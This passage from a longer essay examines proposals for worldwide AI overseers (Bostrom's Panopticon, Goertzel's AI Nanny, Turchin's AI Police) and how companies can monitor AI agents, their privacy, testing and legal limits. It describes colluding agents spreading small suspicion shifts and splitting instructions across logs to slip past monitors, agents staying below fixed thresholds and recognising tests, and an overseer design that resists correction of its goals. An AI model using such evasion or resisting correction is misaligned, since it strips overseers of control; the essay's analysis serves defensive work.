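A few writers have considered an overseer that would watch everyone on earth all the time. None of them is enthusiastic, and they know that an operator or an intruder could abuse it. They take the idea seriously because technology may one day let one person kill millions, and they doubt that anything narrower would reliably stop that person.

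### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

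Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world where it took only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government there could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method, and the government couldn't have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

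Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

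- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence, which doesn't work on people willing to die. If 8,000 of them built an easy bomb and the police stopped 99%, the other 80 could each destroy a city.

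If the weapon were a germ that could kill billions from a single release, the police would have to stop all 8,000 people. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, they would need about a 99.991% chance of stopping each one, assuming the attempts were independent.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. An AI system interprets the video and sound in real time, identifying the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation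 needs them, and humans and AI watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, though he doesn't predict what the price will be. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could pay for itself at that price by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

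Real plotters are so rare that almost all alarms would be false. Even one false alarm per person per year would give the officers about 22 million cases a day. Bostrom thinks people would tolerate many mistakes if they were frightened enough. If easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, he expects there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

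The scheme requires complete coverage and the power to intercept people everywhere, but the judgement about what to investigate could be shared. In one variation, the AI system sends an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. Each state could also monitor its own people, so the scheme doesn't require a pooled record of the whole world.

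But every state would have to take part. A country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, could become a base for attackers. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers would also require a global authority able to compel states to cooperate. He says a single dominant superpower would be enough for this purpose.

### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

Bostrom offers a reason in favour of such a system, but other considerations may outweigh it. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the drawbacks because he takes them to be well known, but he mentions that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anything better.

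Watching individuals would also address only some of the dangers Bostrom describes. It would do little to prevent an experiment from accidentally destroying the world. It might not help with weapons that give an advantage to whichever country strikes first, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could worsen conflict between states.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear, because a worldwide system would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days in advance. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then explain how anyone could turn it into a weapon. Countries also don't always act on clear warnings. The danger of nuclear war was widely recognized during the Cold War, but decades of effort led to only limited disarmament.

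A government could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could switch on the rest at any time.

### The AI Nanny

In Bostrom's scheme, people still decide what to do about an alarm. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers giving most of the control to a machine. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would also have orders to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

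Goertzel expects a Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world in ways nobody can predict. The Nanny's main purpose would be to delay it while people worked out how to make it go well. He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that people are becoming less able to keep watch. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that was reliably good for humanity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable.

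Goertzel would build several limits into the Nanny's goals, but each has a weakness.

| Limit | Intended benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It strongly resists changing its own goals | It doesn't turn into a dictator | It also resists people who want to correct a mistake in those goals |
| It avoids rapid changes to its own intelligence | It stays close to the system its builders tested | Even at the start, it is more intelligent than its supervisors |
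| It avoids actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew | Public opinion restrains it | A minority has no protection if the majority approves of persecuting it |
| It listens to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals | People can point out errors | It may misunderstand this instruction too |
| It hands over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Its rule is temporary | People have to develop the successor while the Nanny blocks technologies that threaten its work |

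Goertzel acknowledges some of these problems and says there is no perfect way to specify the goals. He writes only "Oops" about the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw just after switching the Nanny on.

The handover would pass power to another AI rather than return it to people. Goertzel acknowledges that the 200-year period is arbitrary, and suggests that people could start the Nanny again if they still weren't ready. In a journal article the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

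Goertzel thinks either one group would impose the Nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would install it together, which would require much more cooperation than they showed in 2011. He calls the idea odious, but compares it to government, which he considers both odious and necessary.

### A world police built from narrower AI

Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a global monitoring system that would not need a superhuman machine. Narrow AI does particular tasks, such as recognising faces or finding patterns in large databases. Turchin thinks a state could combine enough of these systems into a global "AI Police" that would find and stop terrorists, makers of biological weapons and anyone secretly building a dangerous AI.

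He expects such a system to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China. The state would first gain a decisive lead over its rivals and confirm it, for instance by reading all their secrets. It would then use the lead to take over the world, set up the AI Police, and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly. The lead might last no more than a year, so the state would have to act quickly.

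Turchin says he doesn't recommend this plan and that there is "nothing good" about it. He would much prefer that countries set up a committee through the United Nations to prevent global disasters, though he thinks the committee would also need an AI Police. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If the state succeeded, the result could be a corrupt or totalitarian world government. He also warns that centralised systems often have a blind spot at their centre, and suggests making everyone's conduct visible to everyone else instead. Even so, he concludes that narrow AI may be humanity's only chance to prevent a hostile superintelligence.

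Goertzel's proposal depends on the machine's judgement, because people couldn't easily overrule it, while Turchin's depends on whoever controls the AI Police. People would have good reason to fear an intelligence service that had just conquered the world, even if they trusted its software completely.

### Building an overseer that is safe enough

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that an AI Nanny may be no easier to build safely than the AI it is meant to delay. According to the online reference entry *Nanny AI*, they think building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superhuman AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people.

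Goertzel finds a similar objection implausible because a Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent, whereas the Nanny would stay roughly as its builders made it. This difference removes only one of the problems. The builders would still have to specify the right goals and check that the Nanny had learned them, and if they failed, they might be unable to switch it off.

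Goertzel's answer also assumes an AI with explicitly written goals. He thought it would be fairly easy to make a Nanny out of such a system, but perhaps much harder with one whose designers poorly understood its inner workings. Today's leading models are closer to the harder case, because developers train them rather than writing their goals into the code, and can explain only part of what happens inside them.

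Turchin's version largely avoids this objection because people would choose the goals and the software would only help enforce them. But he accepts that a world government without advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers. If it built advanced AI to help, it would face the original problem again.

### Whether the world is that vulnerable

Bostrom supports his hypothesis mainly with thought experiments, and it is hard to test against history. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some people do want such power, but neither group is known to have killed anyone with these weapons. Their failures don't refute the hypothesis, because it concerns technologies that would make such attacks much easier.

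Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as drawing balls at random from an urn. A good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts work together. Ćirković argues that experts could similarly map which technologies lead to which others, identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. Bostrom agrees that people should slow dangerous research and speed up protective research when they can tell the two apart. He also points out that studying risks can produce dangerous information, and a good map of black balls would help someone trying to find one.

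Another objection is that new technology can protect people too. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that dangerous technologies have a range of antidotes, and criticises the idea of one remedy for every danger. On this view, technologies are dangerous only when they arrive in the wrong order, and a world that discovered all of them at once would be safe. For example, vaccines and masks might protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance.

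This is a good reason to invest in protection, but an antidote has to be distributed as well as discovered. A vaccine has to reach billions of people in time to stop a virus that an attacker may have to release only once. Some weapons, perhaps including nuclear bombs, may have no antidote. The essay also exaggerates Bostrom's claim, since he says that surveillance and global governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities, not all.

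### Narrower measures

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also track important materials, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and monitor what those people do there. An AI overseer that checked every DNA order in the world would watch only one activity, so it wouldn't have a broad role in the sense used here.

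Such measures would work well against a weapon that needs rare equipment, but much less well against one made from glass and a battery. They may also stop working as equipment gets cheaper. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on the dangers that would remain after governments took these narrower measures, and those dangers may be much smaller than the total.

Ćirković also wants to reduce the number of people who would destroy civilisation. He suspects that totalitarianism creates many of them, and that worldwide surveillance could create more by moving societies towards totalitarianism. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković presents no data for it and proposes further research.

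Bostrom thinks having fewer would-be destroyers would reduce the risk only a little, because nobody knows how many a catastrophe would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in each of six ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million. Halving the number of destroyers helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That interval covers about 0.3 of one range, or 5% of the possibilities. This is at the lower end of Bostrom's estimate that halving the number of destroyers would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

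The same reasoning weakens Ćirković's warning, because doubling the number of destroyers would add only about 5 percentage points to the risk. But the calculation leaves out policing. If the police stopped almost every attacker, doubling the number of attackers would about double the number who got through, so an increase in attackers could undo much of the benefit of surveillance.

### A tyranny that might never end

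Most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, as *Stable totalitarianism* notes. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2005) that this is partly because a regime's survival depends heavily on the choice of successors. He points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that the Chinese could resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. He also thinks rival states help keep such regimes in check.

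To last indefinitely, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, it would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No regime has come close to doing all this, but 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce global risks, thinks advanced AI and surveillance could make it possible.

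A worldwide AI overseer could help a repressive government stay in power. It could find resistance early and detect signs of social change. It could also keep enforcing a leader's orders after he died, so his death might no longer lead to less repression. If one authority ran the system everywhere, people would have no rival country to escape to or learn from.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), he admits this involves guesswork. He warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government, and that unification may be more dangerous than the threats it is meant to prevent.

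Bostrom replies that a well-designed system could reduce the risk of tyranny. If countries start building one in calm times, with safeguards, they may prevent someone else from building a worse one in a panic after a disaster. This is possible, but someone who wanted a dictatorship could make the same argument, and people would have to judge the builders' intentions before the system had a track record.

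### Comparing the two risks

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how much extra risk of tyranny would be worth accepting. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. Over a century, it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If a worldwide overseer halves the annual risk to 0.05%, the chance over a century falls to 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9%. The overseer therefore lowers the chance of a catastrophe over the century by about 4.6 percentage points.

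If permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe, the overseer is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.6 percentage points to the chance of such a tyranny over the century. The limit changes a great deal with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk over a century without the overseer | Risk with it | Most added risk of tyranny worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 points |
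| The world is safer: 0.01% to 0.005% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| The world is more dangerous: 1% to 0.5% | 63.4% | 39.4% | 24.0 points |
| The overseer is less effective: 0.1% to 0.09% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.9 points |
| Narrower measures have already cut the risk: 0.07% to 0.05% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9 points |

The result also depends on how bad tyranny is compared with the catastrophe. Civilisation might recover from the devastation Bostrom defines, whereas a permanent tyranny would never end. If the tyranny is three times as bad, the limit in the first row falls from 4.6 points to about 1.5. If the catastrophe is human extinction and someone considers tyranny only half as bad, the limit rises to about 9.3 points.

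Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance of lasting tyranny over a thousand years is roughly 0.5% per century. Under the assumptions in the first row, the overseer would have to make lasting tyranny about ten times as likely as that before it did more harm than good. In the safer world of the second row, doubling the risk would be enough.

A tenfold increase is plausible, because a worldwide overseer could remove several of the obstacles that have kept tyrannies from lasting. But nobody knows the annual risk of catastrophe or how much an overseer would reduce it, and a supporter and an opponent could each choose reasonable figures that favoured their side. The calculation also leaves out the ordinary harms of constant surveillance and benefits such as less crime.

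Running the overseer for a shorter time doesn't necessarily improve the balance. If the world used it for only 20 years, until better protection was available, the overseer would prevent a catastrophe in about 1% of cases instead of 4.6%. A shorter period also reduces the danger of tyranny if most of that danger comes while the system is running. But if the danger comes mainly at the start, when a few people first gain control of the system, the world would take nearly all the risk for about a fifth of the benefit. Those people would also have to give up control when the 20 years ended.

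## Dividing, limiting and checking the role

A worldwide overseer would combine a pooled record, a single judgement and a single authority, but companies that want to monitor their people and agents can adopt one of these without the others. The table grades four arrangements for a group of companies. The grades are rough judgements. "Good" always means good for the people and companies involved, so an arrangement that is hard to misuse gets a "good" in the last column.

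| Arrangement | Finding spread-out patterns | Avoiding shared errors | Privacy | Resisting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, one judge, one authority | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| One record, read by several different systems | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Separate records, shared alerts | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Local monitoring only | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |

**Finding spread-out patterns.** Both arrangements with one record get a "good" because an analyst can compare any two logs. With separate records, detection depends largely on what the companies share. Suppose ten companies each run 40 of the agents in the scheme that shifts 400 agents' suspicion scores by 0.2 standard deviations each. Each company's combined score averages about 1.3, so it passes the threshold of 3 only about 4% of the time. If the companies warn each other only when they pass the threshold,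 the chance that at least one raises the alarm is about 34%. If every company shares its combined score, however low, they can add up the ten scores and divide by √10. The result averages 4, the same as with a pooled record, and they detect the scheme 84% of the time.

This works only if each company adds up the right 40 agents. It also fails to catch the instruction split between two logs, because each log looks random and neither company has anything to report. Companies that share nothing do worst. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact, no one organisation's controls can address some of the failures.

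**Avoiding shared errors.** Several monitors are better than one, but two that each miss 5% of cases may both miss the same 2.6%. Monitors that read the same record also share its gaps, such as the Codex traffic that may never have reached OpenAI's monitor. Companies with separate records and different monitors avoid both problems, and a company that catches an attack can alert the rest. Without alerts, the monitoring is just as varied, but the other companies get no warning. Both grades should be lower if all the companies buy the same monitoring product.

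**Privacy.** An intruder who gets into a pooled record gets everything at once, and adding readers gives more organisations access to it. Shared alerts reveal much less, though they may name people. Local monitoring is rated "good" only by comparison, since the claims handler's employer still reads her messages.

**Resisting misuse.** When several bodies read one record, each may notice if another abuses it, but whoever holds the record can usually give access to another reader of their choice. Shared alerts can turn into a blacklist. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator seized files on more than 3,000 construction workers that more than 40 companies had used to check job applicants. Some entries concerned union activity or safety complaints. With local monitoring, a chief executive can still misuse the overseer, but only against her own staff and customers.

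Cheap AI reading also weakens Diamond's case for sharing one reader. Many companies may therefore do best to start by sharing scores and alerts, and to use full pooling only for dangers they can't detect any other way.

### Limits on what the overseer may do

At the insurance company, the overseer could read every log, but its only power over people would be to send cases to a small review office. The office could suspend accounts but see only the cases it received. The chief executive could neither search the logs nor order a suspension. An automatic block could still stop a dangerous agent within seconds, but it would have to expire unless the office renewed it. This arrangement protects staff only if the chief executive can't dismiss the reviewers at will, so staff representatives might help appoint them.

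The company could also write down which questions the overseer may answer, log every question, and require an outsider's approval for new ones. But some secrecy may be necessary. Tomašev and colleagues argue that advanced agents will learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so overseers should use hidden triggers and change them, as financial auditors do. A company can tell employees that copying customer files is forbidden without telling them how many copies set off an alarm. It shouldn't keep the rule itself secret, because people would then avoid harmless conduct too.

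A rule limiting what records can be used for can fail if another law overrides it, as happened with Singapore's promise about TraceTogether. Deletion dates are a stronger protection because nobody can repurpose a record that no longer exists. But they also limit what the overseer can find. It needed 36 nights of logs to pick out two colluding agents among 30,000, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days could never do this. Anthropic could check 133 million unmonitored conversations only because it had kept them. One compromise is to delete the content of messages after a month and keep the suspicion scores for a year.

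Manheim and Homewood classify the right to appeal to a human as "remedial" oversight, since it corrects a decision after the fact. The claims handler can use it only if the company tells her about the flag and shows her the evidence. The company can also learn from appeals, but many people never make one. If only one in ten wrongly accused employees appeals, 20 successful appeals suggest about 200 mistakes.

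Finally, the company needs practice in working without the overseer. It could have analysts search a batch of logs once a month without seeing any flags, and occasionally switch the overseer off in one department for a few hours. Doctors may lose skill when AI points things out for them, and searching unaided would let analysts keep some of theirs. Switching the overseer off would let the company find out, before an outage like CrowdStrike's, which work has to stop and which can go on unmonitored.

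### Pooling that hides individuals

An analyst who wants to know what large numbers of people are doing may not need to know who any of them are. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to study how people used Claude without anyone reading their conversations. It worked in four main steps:

1. A Claude model read each conversation and answered set questions, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
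2. Software grouped answers with similar meanings and discarded any group that came from too few conversations or accounts.
3. A Claude model read a sample from each group and wrote a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. A Claude model checked the summaries and removed any group that still revealed something private.

The software then arranged the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic checked the results for 5,000 real conversations, it found no private information in the final groups.

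Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse, and found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. For this work, Anthropic switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and let a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. The same software could therefore hide or identify individuals, depending on a few settings and who was allowed to change them.

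With the privacy protections on, such a system can't do all of an overseer's work. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. At the insurance company, the theft of 4,000 files in one night would be a group of one, so the software would discard it.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the teams only the grouped results. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from those results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the specialists identified nobody, though they linked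 one group to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that Clio's summaries can leak private information. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of real conversations and invented medical ones, and played an attacker who could add conversations. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the patient's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases, and their answers were almost always right. An AI privacy check failed to catch major leaks.

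Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because the attacker's conversations would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic. The target's conversation also has to be in the sample, which it always was in the experiment. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, the attack would fail 99.9% of the time for that reason alone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, and that the Imperial audit didn't consider attackers who do this.

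Random sampling may be a good defence for research, but an overseer that reads every record doesn't have that protection. Employees could also add records just by doing their jobs.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's records can't change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of *e*^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means more privacy. Suppose a company counts how many of its agents copied customer files last night and adds random noise to the count before publishing it. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If 400 agents copied files, the published count would still show that hundreds did, but if only one did, nobody could reliably tell that the true number wasn't zero.

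The guarantee weakens with repetition. After 30 nights, the total *ε* could be as high as 3, which would make the factor about 20. To limit this, a standing monitor would have to add more noise or publish less often. *Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. A language model picks out keywords, and the system adds noise when it groups conversations and counts the keywords. The privacy guarantee holds even if the language model makes mistakes.

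Summaries also lose accuracy. Anthropic warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. The summaries can also exaggerate, such as by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". In Anthropic's original tests, which covered only topics, not judgements about behaviour, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description. Roughly 10% of conversations cover several topics, but the software puts each in only one group. Researchers can't easily catch these errors because they can't read the original conversations. A company could reasonably use such summaries to decide where to look, but not to decide that someone has done wrong.

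### Testing the overseer with planted cases

A company can estimate the overseer's miss rate by secretly adding invented thefts to the logs and counting how many the overseer flags. Suppose the company plants 300 and the overseer catches them all. If the miss rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%.

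With *n* planted cases and no misses, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the company plants 30 cases of each of ten kinds of theft and none are missed, it can say only that the miss rate for any one kind is below about 9.5%.

These limits apply only to cases like the planted ones. If 80% of real thefts resemble them, and the overseer misses 1% of those but half of the rest, it misses 10.8% of real thefts overall. The limits also depend on how varied the planted cases are. If the 300 cases are small variations on ten scripts, and the overseer catches either every version of a script or none, the test gives only as much information as ten cases would, and the limit rises to about 26%.

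The overseer might also recognise an invented case, since many AI models recognise tests. Testers can reduce this risk by creating cases from real logs with small changes, and by keeping the cases away from whoever trains the overseer. They should also plant odd but innocent records to measure false alarms, because an overseer that flagged everything would catch all 300 thefts.

Planted cases can keep human reviewers alert. At many airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and shows screeners afterwards that the weapons weren't real. A company would likewise need to record which cases it had planted so that it didn't punish an innocent employee for an invented theft. It would have to guard this record, since a thief who could add his own theft to it would escape punishment.

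The monthly searches without the overseer provide another check. Suppose the analysts find 20 real cases and the overseer had flagged 16 of them. It caught 80% of the cases the analysts found, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. This figure also leaves out any cases that both missed.

Pooled summaries can help find an overseer's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were, and compared the ratings for each group of conversations with the results of Anthropic's existing misuse detectors. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, Anthropic found that the detectors wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or were discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison takes little effort and can turn up errors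 nobody thought to plant, but it can't reveal errors that both systems make.

### Who checks the checkers

Whoever runs these tests could also hide a bad result. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. Economists in the field had often assumed that people would obey the rules, but Hurwicz pointed out that both they and those who enforce the rules may cheat. Giving every guard another guard would require an endless chain of guards. One solution he considered was to end the chain with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them.

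An organisation can't easily verify that somebody is such a person. Another approach is to have several bodies watch each other. Tomašev and colleagues want multiple independent bodies with the authority to monitor markets of AI agents, investigate incidents and intervene. They also want any AI judges to come from independent bodies whose own performance is strictly assessed. They warn, without claiming to have a solution, that powerful people or the agents could capture any central systems that remain and disable them or use them as weapons.

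How much several bodies help depends on how many must agree. Suppose there are three, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt, and an honest one notices a real abuse 80% of the time. If they are independent, the chances are:

| Bodies needed to act | Corrupt bodies can act without an honest one | Honest bodies can stop a real abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 98% |
| Two | 2.8% | 81% |
| All three | 0.1% | 37% |

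The best rule depends on the decision. It would make sense to let any one body publish a warning, since a false warning is usually easier to correct than a hidden abuse. It would also make sense to require two bodies to agree before anyone punishes a person or changes what the overseer looks for. If one minister appoints all three bodies, they are no longer independent and the table is far too optimistic.

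Some existing practices could help. Idowu and colleagues describe "probity advisers" on construction projects, who sit in on contract meetings only to check that nobody makes a secret deal. Regulators also rotate staff so that they don't gradually adopt the views of the industry they oversee. An insurance company could invite an outside observer to its review office and rotate the reviewers, though it would lose some of their experience each time.

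Who pays the checkers also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. An overseer's judgments are also harder to recheck than pollution readings.

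### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and overrule or stop the systems. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes human oversight works, without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires. A company could comply on paper by hiring someone to approve whatever the system recommends.

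Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover an overseer that searches the text of emails for signs of anger.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further, but covers only people who find work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million by the Commission's estimate. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists its main protections. Platforms may not let an algorithm fire people, monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. They must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems. Workers can contest significant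 decisions and have a human review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Unions warn that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). The Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow, and many workers won't have the full protection until those governments act.

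California's No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, applies when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says a person must provide their own evidence, not simply approve the system's decision. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes a weaker test, in which the reviewer can also use the information the system relied on. On that reading, a manager could confirm the accusation against the claims handler by checking the log the system used, which has her name on it. If the manager can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it.

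The employer must also tell the employee that it relied mainly on an automated system, and describe the data about her if she asks. But these duties apply only if the employer relied "primarily" on the system, and an employer can claim that a manager made the decision and treated the overseer's report as one factor among several. The studies of automation bias suggest that such a manager may still follow the machine. The law covers only employees. A broader version, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have protected contractors, including people in a position like that of Britain's sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed.

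A separate California law, effective 1 January 2027, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. National Law Review notes that the law exempts tools used to ensure safety, but that the scope of this exemption remains unclear. An employer might argue, for example, that detecting anger in employees prevents violence.

No comparable rule yet requires AI developers to let outsiders check how they monitor their own agents, so most of the recent progress is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The agreement is described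 as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.
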